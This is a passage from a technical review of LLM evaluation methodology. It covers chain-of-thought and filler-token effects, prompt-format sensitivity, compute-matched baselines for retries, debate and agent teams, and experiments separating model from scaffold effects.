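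In the examples about a different problem, the new numbers also made each final answer wrong, which confounds the result. When the researchers changed the wording but kept the numbers and answers, text-davinci-002 solved 32.8% of the problems.

Flan-PaLM did equally well with every kind of reasoning, so the layout accounts for its entire 42-point gain. It had probably already learned to write out solutions during training, and the examples only had to prompt it to do so.

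Many recent models reason step by step without being shown examples, so a prompt has less to add. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) added a request for step-by-step reasoning to 200 questions, and the accuracy of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. But the questions were about common misconceptions, social bias and facts about AI, which may need little reasoning, so the small gains may be due to the questions as much as the models. The benefit already depended on the questions in 2022, when step-by-step prompting raised PaLM's score by 39 points on GSM8K but only 1.8 on ASDiv.

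On GSM8K, the structured reasoning block in Liu's factorial experiment had a Shapley value of only 0.023 with an 8-billion-parameter model. That value isn't comparable with the 2022 gains, because Liu's agents could write over up to four steps with or without the block.

### Dots that help

LaMDA's failure to use dots might have been specific to LaMDA. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The transformers solved every puzzle when there were dots between the puzzle and the answer. Without dots, their accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps.

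A dot can help because a transformer computes at every position in the text. At each dot, the network can add one pair of strings and then search for a third that completes the sum. At the answer position, it only has to check whether it found a match at any dot.

Dots can't replace all reasoning, though. A transformer processes them in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so it can carry the result of one step into the next. Pfau and colleagues explain that a long enough chain of thought lets transformers solve problems that they shouldn't be able to solve with dots alone, such as whether two points in a network are connected. If dots fail to raise a score, that rules out only a benefit from extra parallel computation.

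The small transformers also needed special training on solutions that split into independent parts, and in earlier tests Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots. Some newer models do gain without that training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. It gained only 3 points when it had to add two remembered facts, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing on addition.

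Filler before the question gave no gain, so prompt length isn't the cause. Brauer and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the dots from a first question into its work on a second. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer to the second question 13% of the time, so the state at the dots evidently holds results that the model uses.

Dots are no longer an inert control for these models. Suppose a planning prompt, or a tool like the think tool, raises the score by 10 points over writing nothing, and filler of the same length raises it by 8. The advice in the prompt would then account for at most 2 points. Comparing the prompt only with filler can also mislead, because filler can lower scores. On a robot-planning test, Wei and colleagues found that dots lowered PaLM's score from 80.8% to 74.2%. A reasoning prompt may beat such dots partly because the dots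 lowered the score, so an experimenter needs to compare it with both filler and writing nothing. The choice of filler also matters, since scrambled numbers and letters raised DeepSeek V3's score by about 10 points less than orderly ones did on the Mozart type of question.

### Finding the answer

Some researchers study written reasoning by corrupting parts of it and checking whether the model's answer changes. The last sentence usually states the answer, and the model may copy it, so errors near the end could change the answer most often even if the last steps aren't the most important.

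*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes two controls for testing whether a model follows the reasoning steps or copies the final answer. One deletes the final sentence, "The answer is" followed by a number, and leaves the steps intact. If errors near the end matter less after the deletion, their earlier effect came from the answer's position. The other keeps the correct steps but puts a wrong number in the final sentence, so a model that follows the steps gives a different answer from one that copies the last line.

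A template can also raise the score just by making answers easier for the marking program to find. The plain examples in the 2022 experiments also used the phrase "The answer is", which guards against this. Gringras read the responses next to their scores and found that a faulty search pattern had produced a false gap of 48 points on factual questions.

With Gemini 3 Pro, the share of unreadable multiple-choice answers rose from 1.0% to 3.4% in a ReAct scaffold, where the model alternates between thoughts and tool calls. The scaffold lowered the score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as wrong, and raised it by 0.6 points if they were excluded. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a customer who needs answers in a fixed form, but the resulting drop isn't evidence that the scaffold makes the model reason worse.

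### One template, many formats

A prompt's formatting can change scores substantially even when its meaning stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points across prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators and spacing. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions. How well a format worked with one model was only weakly related to how well it worked with another, so comparing two models in a single format can favour either one.

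The choice of prompt format adds uncertainty that testing on more tasks can't remove. Suppose the scores of equivalent formats have a standard deviation of 4 points. If a developer compares one format of a new template with one format of the old, the choice of formats alone gives the difference a standard error of about 5.7 points. Averaging over ten formats of each template reduces this to about 1.8 points.

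The best of ten equally good formats typically scores about 6 points above their average, so a developer who tries several formats for the new template but not for the old one can easily measure a gain even if the new template is no better. FormatSpread, an algorithm from the 2023 paper, addresses this by sampling plausible formats and reporting the range of scores. A gain can be credited to the new template when it scores higher than the old one across such a sample.

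Wei and colleagues ran a similar, smaller test. Three people wrote reasoning for the same examples, and one of them also wrote a terser version. Every version raised LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K above the 6.5% it scored with examples without reasoning, but the gain ranged from 4.6 points (to 11.1%) to 11.1 points (to 17.6%).

### Every combination for one sum

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a factorial experiment on the parts of a prompt, using the sum "3+2=". They put one of seven instructions or none before the sum, along with any subset of ten solved sums, five right and five wrong. They gave all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts to two models, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The score was the probability that the next token would be "5", divided by its probability after "3+2=" alone.

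Adding up a fixed effect for each part explains 72% of the variation for Mistral and about 76% for GPT-OSS. Liu attributes these figures to a model with pairwise interactions, but they come from separate effects alone. Including interactions among up to four of the solved sums raises them to about 86% and 80%. Two wrong sums together usually did less harm than their separate effects added up. The regressions included no interactions between instructions and solved sums, so the experiment does not show whether a good instruction protects a model from bad examples.

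An instruction's meaning didn't reliably predict its effect. Telling Mistral that addition means subtracting raised its score by 0.13, compared with 0.18 for telling it to add. With GPT-OSS, "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered the score by 3.06, slightly more than "Ignore what I say next" did. The control, a single underscore, lowered it by only 0.23, so adding text doesn't by itself explain the larger drops.

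The scoring may be partly responsible because it counts only the next token. An instruction that led GPT-OSS to begin with a sentence such as "The answer is 5" would look harmful even if the answer was right. Scoring a short reply instead of one token would test this.

### When a scaffold removes the answer options

Format effects can also be mistaken for scaffold effects. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, refusals, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

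On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The ReAct scaffold lowered this rate by 0.8 points, as did a scaffold with a critic that reviews the first answer. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scaffolds as equivalent. A map-reduce scaffold lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call (a worker), and combines the results in a final call. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the scaffold rarely passed the answer options to the workers, which in effect turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. In 150 recorded runs, the options appeared in half of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

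Gringras then gave the options back to the workers and tested five models on 200 questions. Across the five models, the share of safe or correct answers was 85.4% when the models were asked directly, 68.1% with map-reduce, and 78.4% with map-reduce once the options were restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4. The workers' new prompts also told them to consider the options, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

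A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same 220 questions.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the gaps between the two reflect both the format and the marking. The gaps are large enough to change which of the five models looks least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in open answers.

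Within each format, adding a scaffold made almost no difference. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right both with and without it, and 837 open answers right with it compared with 843 without. But this scaffold never removed the answer options, because it sent the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. The result therefore doesn't show that scaffolds affect safety scores only by changing the format. The test that restored the options to map-reduce is better evidence about that scaffold, which still scored 7 points below direct answers.

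An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. With map-reduce, sycophancy rose by 16.8 points in Opus 4.6 and fell by 18.8 in Llama 4. On the bias benchmark, the critic scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information. On questions that the passage does answer, the scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, although the model had access to the answer options throughout.

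The wording of the review probably contributes to this. In a further test on 300 bias questions, Gringras changed only how insistently the instructions told the model to look for bias. Mild instructions changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. The most insistent instructions lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Every version used the same number of model calls, so extra computation can't explain these losses.

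## Retries, debate and teams of agents: separating design from extra computation

Gringras's test of review instructions held the number of model calls fixed, but few comparisons of scaffolds do. A review step, a debate round or an extra agent usually adds more text and more attempts, so a higher score may come from the design or from the extra computation. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a compute-matched baseline, which is a simpler system allowed to use as much computation as the one under test.

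### What retries add on their own

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time, and a checker, such as a set of tests, can recognise a correct answer. If three attempts are independent, they all fail with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one succeeds 78% of the time. The score nearly doubles without any improvement in the agent's reasoning.

The gain is much smaller without a checker. An agent that takes a majority vote over three answers will be right about 35% of the time if all wrong answers are the same, and about 50% if they are all different and it breaks ties at random.

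Attempts at the same task are also rarely independent, because some tasks are too hard for the agent. If an agent solves half its tasks 80% of the time and the other half never, it averages 40%, but three attempts with a checker raise its score only to 50%. Real agents behave somewhat like this. SWE-agent's six runs together solved 33% of the tasks, whereas six independent attempts at its usual 18% success rate would have solved about 70%.

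The same example gives a fair baseline for self-repair, in which the model revises a failed attempt instead of starting again. After one attempt, 60% of the tasks remain unsolved, and a fresh attempt would solve 13% of those, adding 8 points to the score. If a repair step fixes 20% of the failures, it adds 12 points. A plain ablation would show a 12-point gain from repair, but if a repair uses as much computation as a fresh attempt, only 4 of those points come from repairing rather than retrying.

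### Simple baselines on HumanEval

*Reflexion* (2023) reports one of the best-known gains from self-repair. When the agent's code fails a test, it writes a note on what went wrong and tries again. The agent scored 91% on HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it did worse than GPT-4 alone.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested Reflexion and two other agents against much simpler ones. LDB debugs code that fails the example tests in the problem description, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. The simple agents used the same example tests:

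- retry calls the model again, up to five times, until its code passes;
- warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way;
- escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best of the three elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

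The researchers concluded that nobody had shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains on HumanEval, though they allowed that harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench might need these methods. They argued that accuracy alone can't identify a better design, because retrying can raise it almost without limit when a checker is available. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand attempts per problem and over 30% with a million.

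### Debate against voting

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The natural baseline is a vote among copies that never communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the results of nine studies of multi-agent systems. The team had beaten a single answer from the model in 123 comparisons, but it no longer led in 53 of them when the baseline was repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 leads had been larger than chance would easily explain in the first place. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts are weak evidence of how often such gains vanish in the literature as a whole.

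One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), contains an unusually clean comparison of debate and voting. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before reading each other's. The debate therefore used more computation than the vote, but discussion lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would have made discussion appear to add 4.5 points.

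Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can lower a score. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

- change in accuracy per round = (1 − p)a − pb

If each round corrects a fraction a of the wrong answers and makes a fraction b of the right ones wrong, accuracy moves towards a/(a + b) from either side and stays there once it reaches it. For example, if a round corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, that level is 67%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. In practice, a and b probably depend on how many of the other agents are right, which the formula doesn't include.

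The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that reviews its own work. A checker that blocks harmful changes reduces b and raises the level towards 100%.

Matching a debate's cost takes more samples than it has calls, because the agents also have to read one another's messages. With K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest messages, the number of single answers that use the same number of tokens is

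- KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers.

On 250 difficult exam questions, that debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over only 16 answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 in the debate's, so the debate may still have a small advantage. A control in which each message came from a debate about a different question scored 55.0%, so the content of the other agents' messages added only about 2 points.

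A second task was meant to favour communication. Five agents had to choose among four candidates, and each saw only part of the evidence. Debate solved 18.2% of the cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents with the same partial evidence and almost the same number of tokens. Agents given messages from unrelated cases solved 24.8%, random guessing would have solved 25%, and a single call with all the evidence solved 92.5%. The evidence that all the agents shared pointed to a wrong candidate, so voters nearly always agreed on it, and anything that disturbed this agreement would have raised the score. Debate's lead over voting therefore doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. A baseline with equal computation doesn't replace an inert control, such as the unrelated messages, because the two rule out different explanations.

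### Teams of agents under equal limits

Many multi-agent systems divide the work instead of debating one answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. The best result was on financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. The worst was on planning in Minecraft, where agents working separately scored 17.0% and a single agent 56.8%.

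The researchers attribute the difference to how easily each task can be divided among agents. One agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, but crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The team of agents split that work into looking up a recipe, checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and doing the crafting.

The financial result also shows that little of a team's gain may come from teamwork. Agents that worked separately, with a final step that only combined their outputs, scored about 55%, which is 57% higher than the single agent in relative terms. That accounts for roughly 20 points of the 28-point gain. Coordination accounts for at most the other 8, and some of those may come from extra computation. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps but not the same number of tokens, and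 they put the overhead of a coordinated team at 285% relative to a single agent.

They also found that adding agents tends to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the arithmetic for debate, since a strong agent starts with more correct answers that can be changed to wrong ones. The threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

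Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams while matching their thinking tokens, the text that a model writes before its answer. They note that Anthropic, in a 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system, had already attributed much of such systems' advantage to extra computation. They tested four models and five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams. In the sequential team, each agent passes its work to the next. In the ensemble, a judge picks one of several independent answers.

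| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate scores much higher than a single agent at the 100-token limit, but the single agent leads by 3 points at 1,000 tokens, and the two are nearly tied at 10,000. An experiment run only at 100 tokens would therefore overstate the benefit of debate. The 100-token result is also the least reliable. More than two fifths of debate's lead at that limit comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on one of the two question sets, and Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting did not accurately control its thinking.

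Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single agent. An agent computes its messages from the context it has seen, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than that context does (the data processing inequality). A perfect reasoner would therefore never do worse with the full context than with a summary. Actual models reason imperfectly, and a summary can help them by removing distractions. The sequential team did better than the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

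The budget for tuning a team matters as well as the budget for running it. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to improve the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Both searches could make the same total number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team then solved 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team had more computation in the test, where it made 1.8 times as many calls per task. But it had fewer chances to improve its prompts during tuning, because each trial run used more calls. When both had the same number of trial runs instead, they each scored 73.9%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of a planner or critic.

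### A forty-fold difference in tokens

Token use also varies between complete coding scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Their count of tokens per solved task includes those used on failed tasks.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
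|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points for the same model, and the 95% interval for even the largest gap reaches zero. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose but took only slightly more turns.

That ratio probably overstates the difference in computation. The other two scaffolds report all their tokens, including text the provider has cached from earlier turns. Goose reports only a total, which averages 550 to 750 tokens per turn. This is very little for an agent that has to resend its instructions and history each turn, so the total may leave out repeated text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that token accounting may contribute to the gap, but consider the ratio robust because it compares totals. The two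 scaffolds that count tokens the same way differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) calculated costs from each provider's prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of three scaffolds cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest but did not solve a detectably larger share of tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap in cost was 8%.

### What to match

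Every way of matching two systems favours some designs over others.

| Matched resource | Designs it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Attempts or model calls | Those with long calls, such as debates in which agents read many messages |
| Output tokens | Those that write little but send long instructions |
| Total tokens | Those that resend little text, even if resending is cheap |
| Money | Those that use cheap models or cached text |
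| Time | Those that work in parallel, such as votes |

Liu and Han compared scaffolds using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 coding tasks. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent each solved 82.7% and OpenCode solved 82.9%, at average costs within about 3% of one another. When Liu and Han counted every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Claude Code typically writes the least, but the output limit doesn't count the 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions it sends with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

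The agents also did not know about the limit while they worked. An agent that knows its limit might skip a final check or start editing sooner, so cutting off finished runs measures how much computation a scaffold usually uses, not how well it can work within a limit. A fairer test would tell the agents the limit and run them again.

Which resource to hold equal when comparing two systems depends on the claim. Someone choosing an agent to buy cares about money or waiting time. A researcher who wants to know why a score rose should match computation instead, because prices change over time and can favour companies with economies of scale, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. The retry baseline and the team of agents also need the same checker, since if only one of them can run the tests, it has an unfair advantage.

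Comparing two systems often doesn't require them to use exactly the same amount of computation. If a simple system uses no more computation than an elaborate one and scores at least as well, the comparison shows no gain from the elaborate design. To show a gain, the elaborate system has to beat a simple one that uses at least as much computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi bases his audit on this rule, so he leaves a case undecided when the elaborate system wins but also uses more computation.

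### Accuracy plotted against cost

Experimenters can avoid choosing one budget in advance by running each system at several budgets, plotting accuracy against computation, and comparing the curves over the range of budgets they share. In Tran and Kiela's results, the curves for debate and the single agent cross somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tokens, so a comparison at a single budget could favour either.

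Differences in budget can matter more than the scaffold. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.274 out of 1 at its high effort setting and 0.447 at its maximum setting, which cost about ten times as much. Across all 23 agents tested, score and cost had a rank correlation of 0.80. That correlation can't show how much extra computation helps, because expensive models are often better. The comparison within Opus 5.5 is more direct because it uses the same model.

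*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) includes such plots for nine benchmarks, with cost in both dollars and tokens. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's small model o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to draw a separate curve for each scaffold. They found that changing from a general scaffold to a specialised one could make the same accuracy up to about 100 times cheaper, and that some scaffolds might suit low budgets and others high ones. The curves help a buyer choose a combination of model and scaffold, but because the points on each curve are mostly different models, they don't show how a scaffold would perform with the same model and a larger budget.

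If an experimenter tries a simple baseline at 20 budgets and reports its best score, that score is likely to be too high because of luck, as is the best score from several prompt formats. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the budget on one half of the tasks and measuring the score on the other half.

Defenders of elaborate scaffolds can fairly argue that making good use of computation is itself a merit. A single agent often stops improving as its budget grows, so a design that keeps improving has an advantage. Tran and Kiela's single agent gained less than 1 point between 1,000 and 10,000 thinking tokens, while the ensemble gained almost 9. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one question set, the ensemble went from 25 points behind the single agent to 3 points ahead, though that lead is within the margin of error.

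However, the ensemble is little more than repeated sampling with a judge. To show that an elaborate design helps, its developers have to compare it with the best simple way to spend the same budget, not just with one agent that thinks for longer. Voting suits short answers that are easy to compare, and retries suit tasks that have a checker. For a long report or a design document, where neither works, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends sampling several versions and having one further call read them all and produce the final answer. If a team of agents still scores higher than this at the budgets that matter to its users, its structure has added something beyond extra attempts.

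## Model or scaffold: experiments that vary both

Giving two scaffolds the same amount of computation makes comparing them fairer, but the result still covers only the model tested. Another model might reverse it, as when retrieval helped two weaker models write simulator files but hurt a stronger one. Experimenters can measure this dependence by running several models in several scaffolds. These experiments are also relevant to a wider dispute about whether agents' scores differ mainly because of their models or their scaffolds.

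The interaction formula for two components also works when the choice of model replaces one of them. The interaction is zero when changing the scaffold adds the same number of points to both models' scores.

### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds and preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were:

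- ReAct, the loop of thoughts and tool calls that Gringras also tested;
- planner-actor-rater, in which one role plans, a second uses the tools, and a third checks the answer and can ask for more work;
- planner-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy at Level 2. The figures in brackets leave out attempts that a software fault ended early.

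| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's main measure is the scaffold gap, a model's score with its best scaffold minus its score with its worst. The first hypothesis was that at least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1. Haiku's gap was 23 points, because the planner-executor scaffold halved its score. The largest gap in the study is 28 points, for Opus at Level 2 when the faulty attempts are excluded.

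The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive even if the scaffolds are equally good. A 95% interval for this gap will therefore nearly always exclude zero. Starace reads GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap of 5.8 points as borderline evidence of an effect because its interval, 1.9 to 13.2, excludes zero. But the interval for the plain difference between the same two scaffolds, −1.6 to 13.2, includes zero.

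### A fault that hid one gap and created another

During the study, Anthropic's servers began to return an error code that its published software library couldn't parse. The fault interrupted 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. With Opus at Level 2, it interrupted 43 of the planner-actor-rater scaffold's 258 attempts. The scaffold answered 180 correctly, which is 69.8% of all attempts, or 83.7% of the 215 that weren't interrupted. ReAct scored 55.8% either way, so excluding the interrupted attempts widens the planner-actor-rater scaffold's lead from 14 to 28 points.

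The true gap probably lies in between. The error arose when the scaffold had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's context. This happens in long attempts, which are likely to be on harder questions. If Opus would have solved half of the 43 attempts that hit the error, the gap would be about 22 points. Starace also reports a gap of 13.7 points on the 80 questions that every pairing of model and scaffold completed at least once. That figure still counts attempts that hit the error as wrong, so it isn't evidence against a larger gap. A better check would average the error-free attempts at each question and compare the scaffolds question by question.

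At Level 1 the fault had the opposite effect. ReAct was Opus's best scaffold there, and the fault lowered the scores of the other two, which produced a gap of 13 points. Excluding the faulty attempts, the gap is 3 points.

### Different tools in the baseline

The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ran an unmodified ReAct from a public software package, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. As Starace acknowledges, comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the control loop and the tools, and only the two planning scaffolds differ just in structure.

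For Opus at Level 2, those two differ by 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both have the planning step and the search tool, so the 28-point gap could come from either one or from the combination. Running the ReAct loop with the search tool and the editor would separate these explanations.

The same confound affects the study's best-known negative result. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, and rejected this because Opus had the largest Level 2 gap. Without the faulty attempts, the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points at Level 1, as predicted, but 26, 22 and 28 at Level 2. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the Level 2 differences are 26.2, 3.5 and 1.3 points, which is the predicted order. But Gemini's difference is 10.9 points, so model strength isn't the only factor. Five models are too few to settle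 the question, and differences in the scaffolds' browser tools may explain much of the evidence against the prediction.

The evidence for an interaction, meaning that the scaffolds affect different models differently, is much stronger. A regression with a separate scaffold effect for each model fits far better than one with the same effect for every model (p < 0.0001). The clearest case is Haiku and Gemini in the two planning scaffolds, which have the same tools. Moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-executor lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, an interaction of 37 points, and neither model's 95% interval includes zero. Perhaps Haiku writes worse plans and needs the rater to send it back to try again, though Starace didn't test this.

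The size of these effects may also reflect the fact that the models' built-in reasoning was off. Starace had intended to use it but switched it off to control costs. A separate planning step probably adds more to a model that can't reason at length before it acts.

### Three models and three scaffolds on coding tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the stronger claim that on long tasks, and among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. They tested three models in three scaffolds of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each pairing twice. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

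| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁, minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| H₂, improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| H₃, full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| Scaffold variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

A model's scaffold variance is the average squared distance of its three scores from their mean. GLM-5.1's mean is 58.17, and its scores differ from that by −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33 points. The squares of these differences are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, which average 29.56. A scaffold's model variance is calculated the same way, from the scores in its row. The scaffold variances average 18.48 and the model variances 2.37, which gives the reported ratio of 7.80.

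Both averages include the interaction. A variance decomposition separates it out, because in a complete grid the variance of all nine scores is exactly the sum of three parts:

- the variance of the three scaffold averages (53.2, 58.0 and 63.2), which is 16.7;
- the variance of the three model averages (58.2, 59.0 and 57.2), which is 0.6;
- the interaction, which is the remaining 1.8.

So the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in this grid, the model for 3% and the interaction between them for 9%. Most of the average "model variance" of 2.37 is interaction, or noise that looks like it.

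### What the ratio depends on

Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the three scaffolds to differ in features that they expected to affect reliability. These choices are likely to produce more variance between scaffolds than between models, which limits what can be concluded from the ratio of 7.80. They do restrict their thesis to comparable models and say that the ratio isn't universal.

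In Starace's results, the ratio depends heavily on which models are included. At Level 2, without the faulty attempts, the same calculation gives about 0.3 for all five models, which means models matter more than scaffolds. Dropping Haiku and Sonnet, which leaves the three flagship models, raises the ratio to about 2.5, which means scaffolds matter more. Both calculations use the same scaffolds and questions.

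The denominator of the ratio is also very uncertain. Within one scaffold, the best and worst models in the grid differ by 2.5 to 5 points. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, so differences of this size could easily come from the choice of tasks. The grid is therefore almost no evidence about how much the models differ. Noise tends to inflate a small variance, so the true ratio could be larger than 7.80. The grid is still decent evidence that the full scaffold is better than the minimal one, since H₃ beat H₁ by 8.5 to 13 points with every model.

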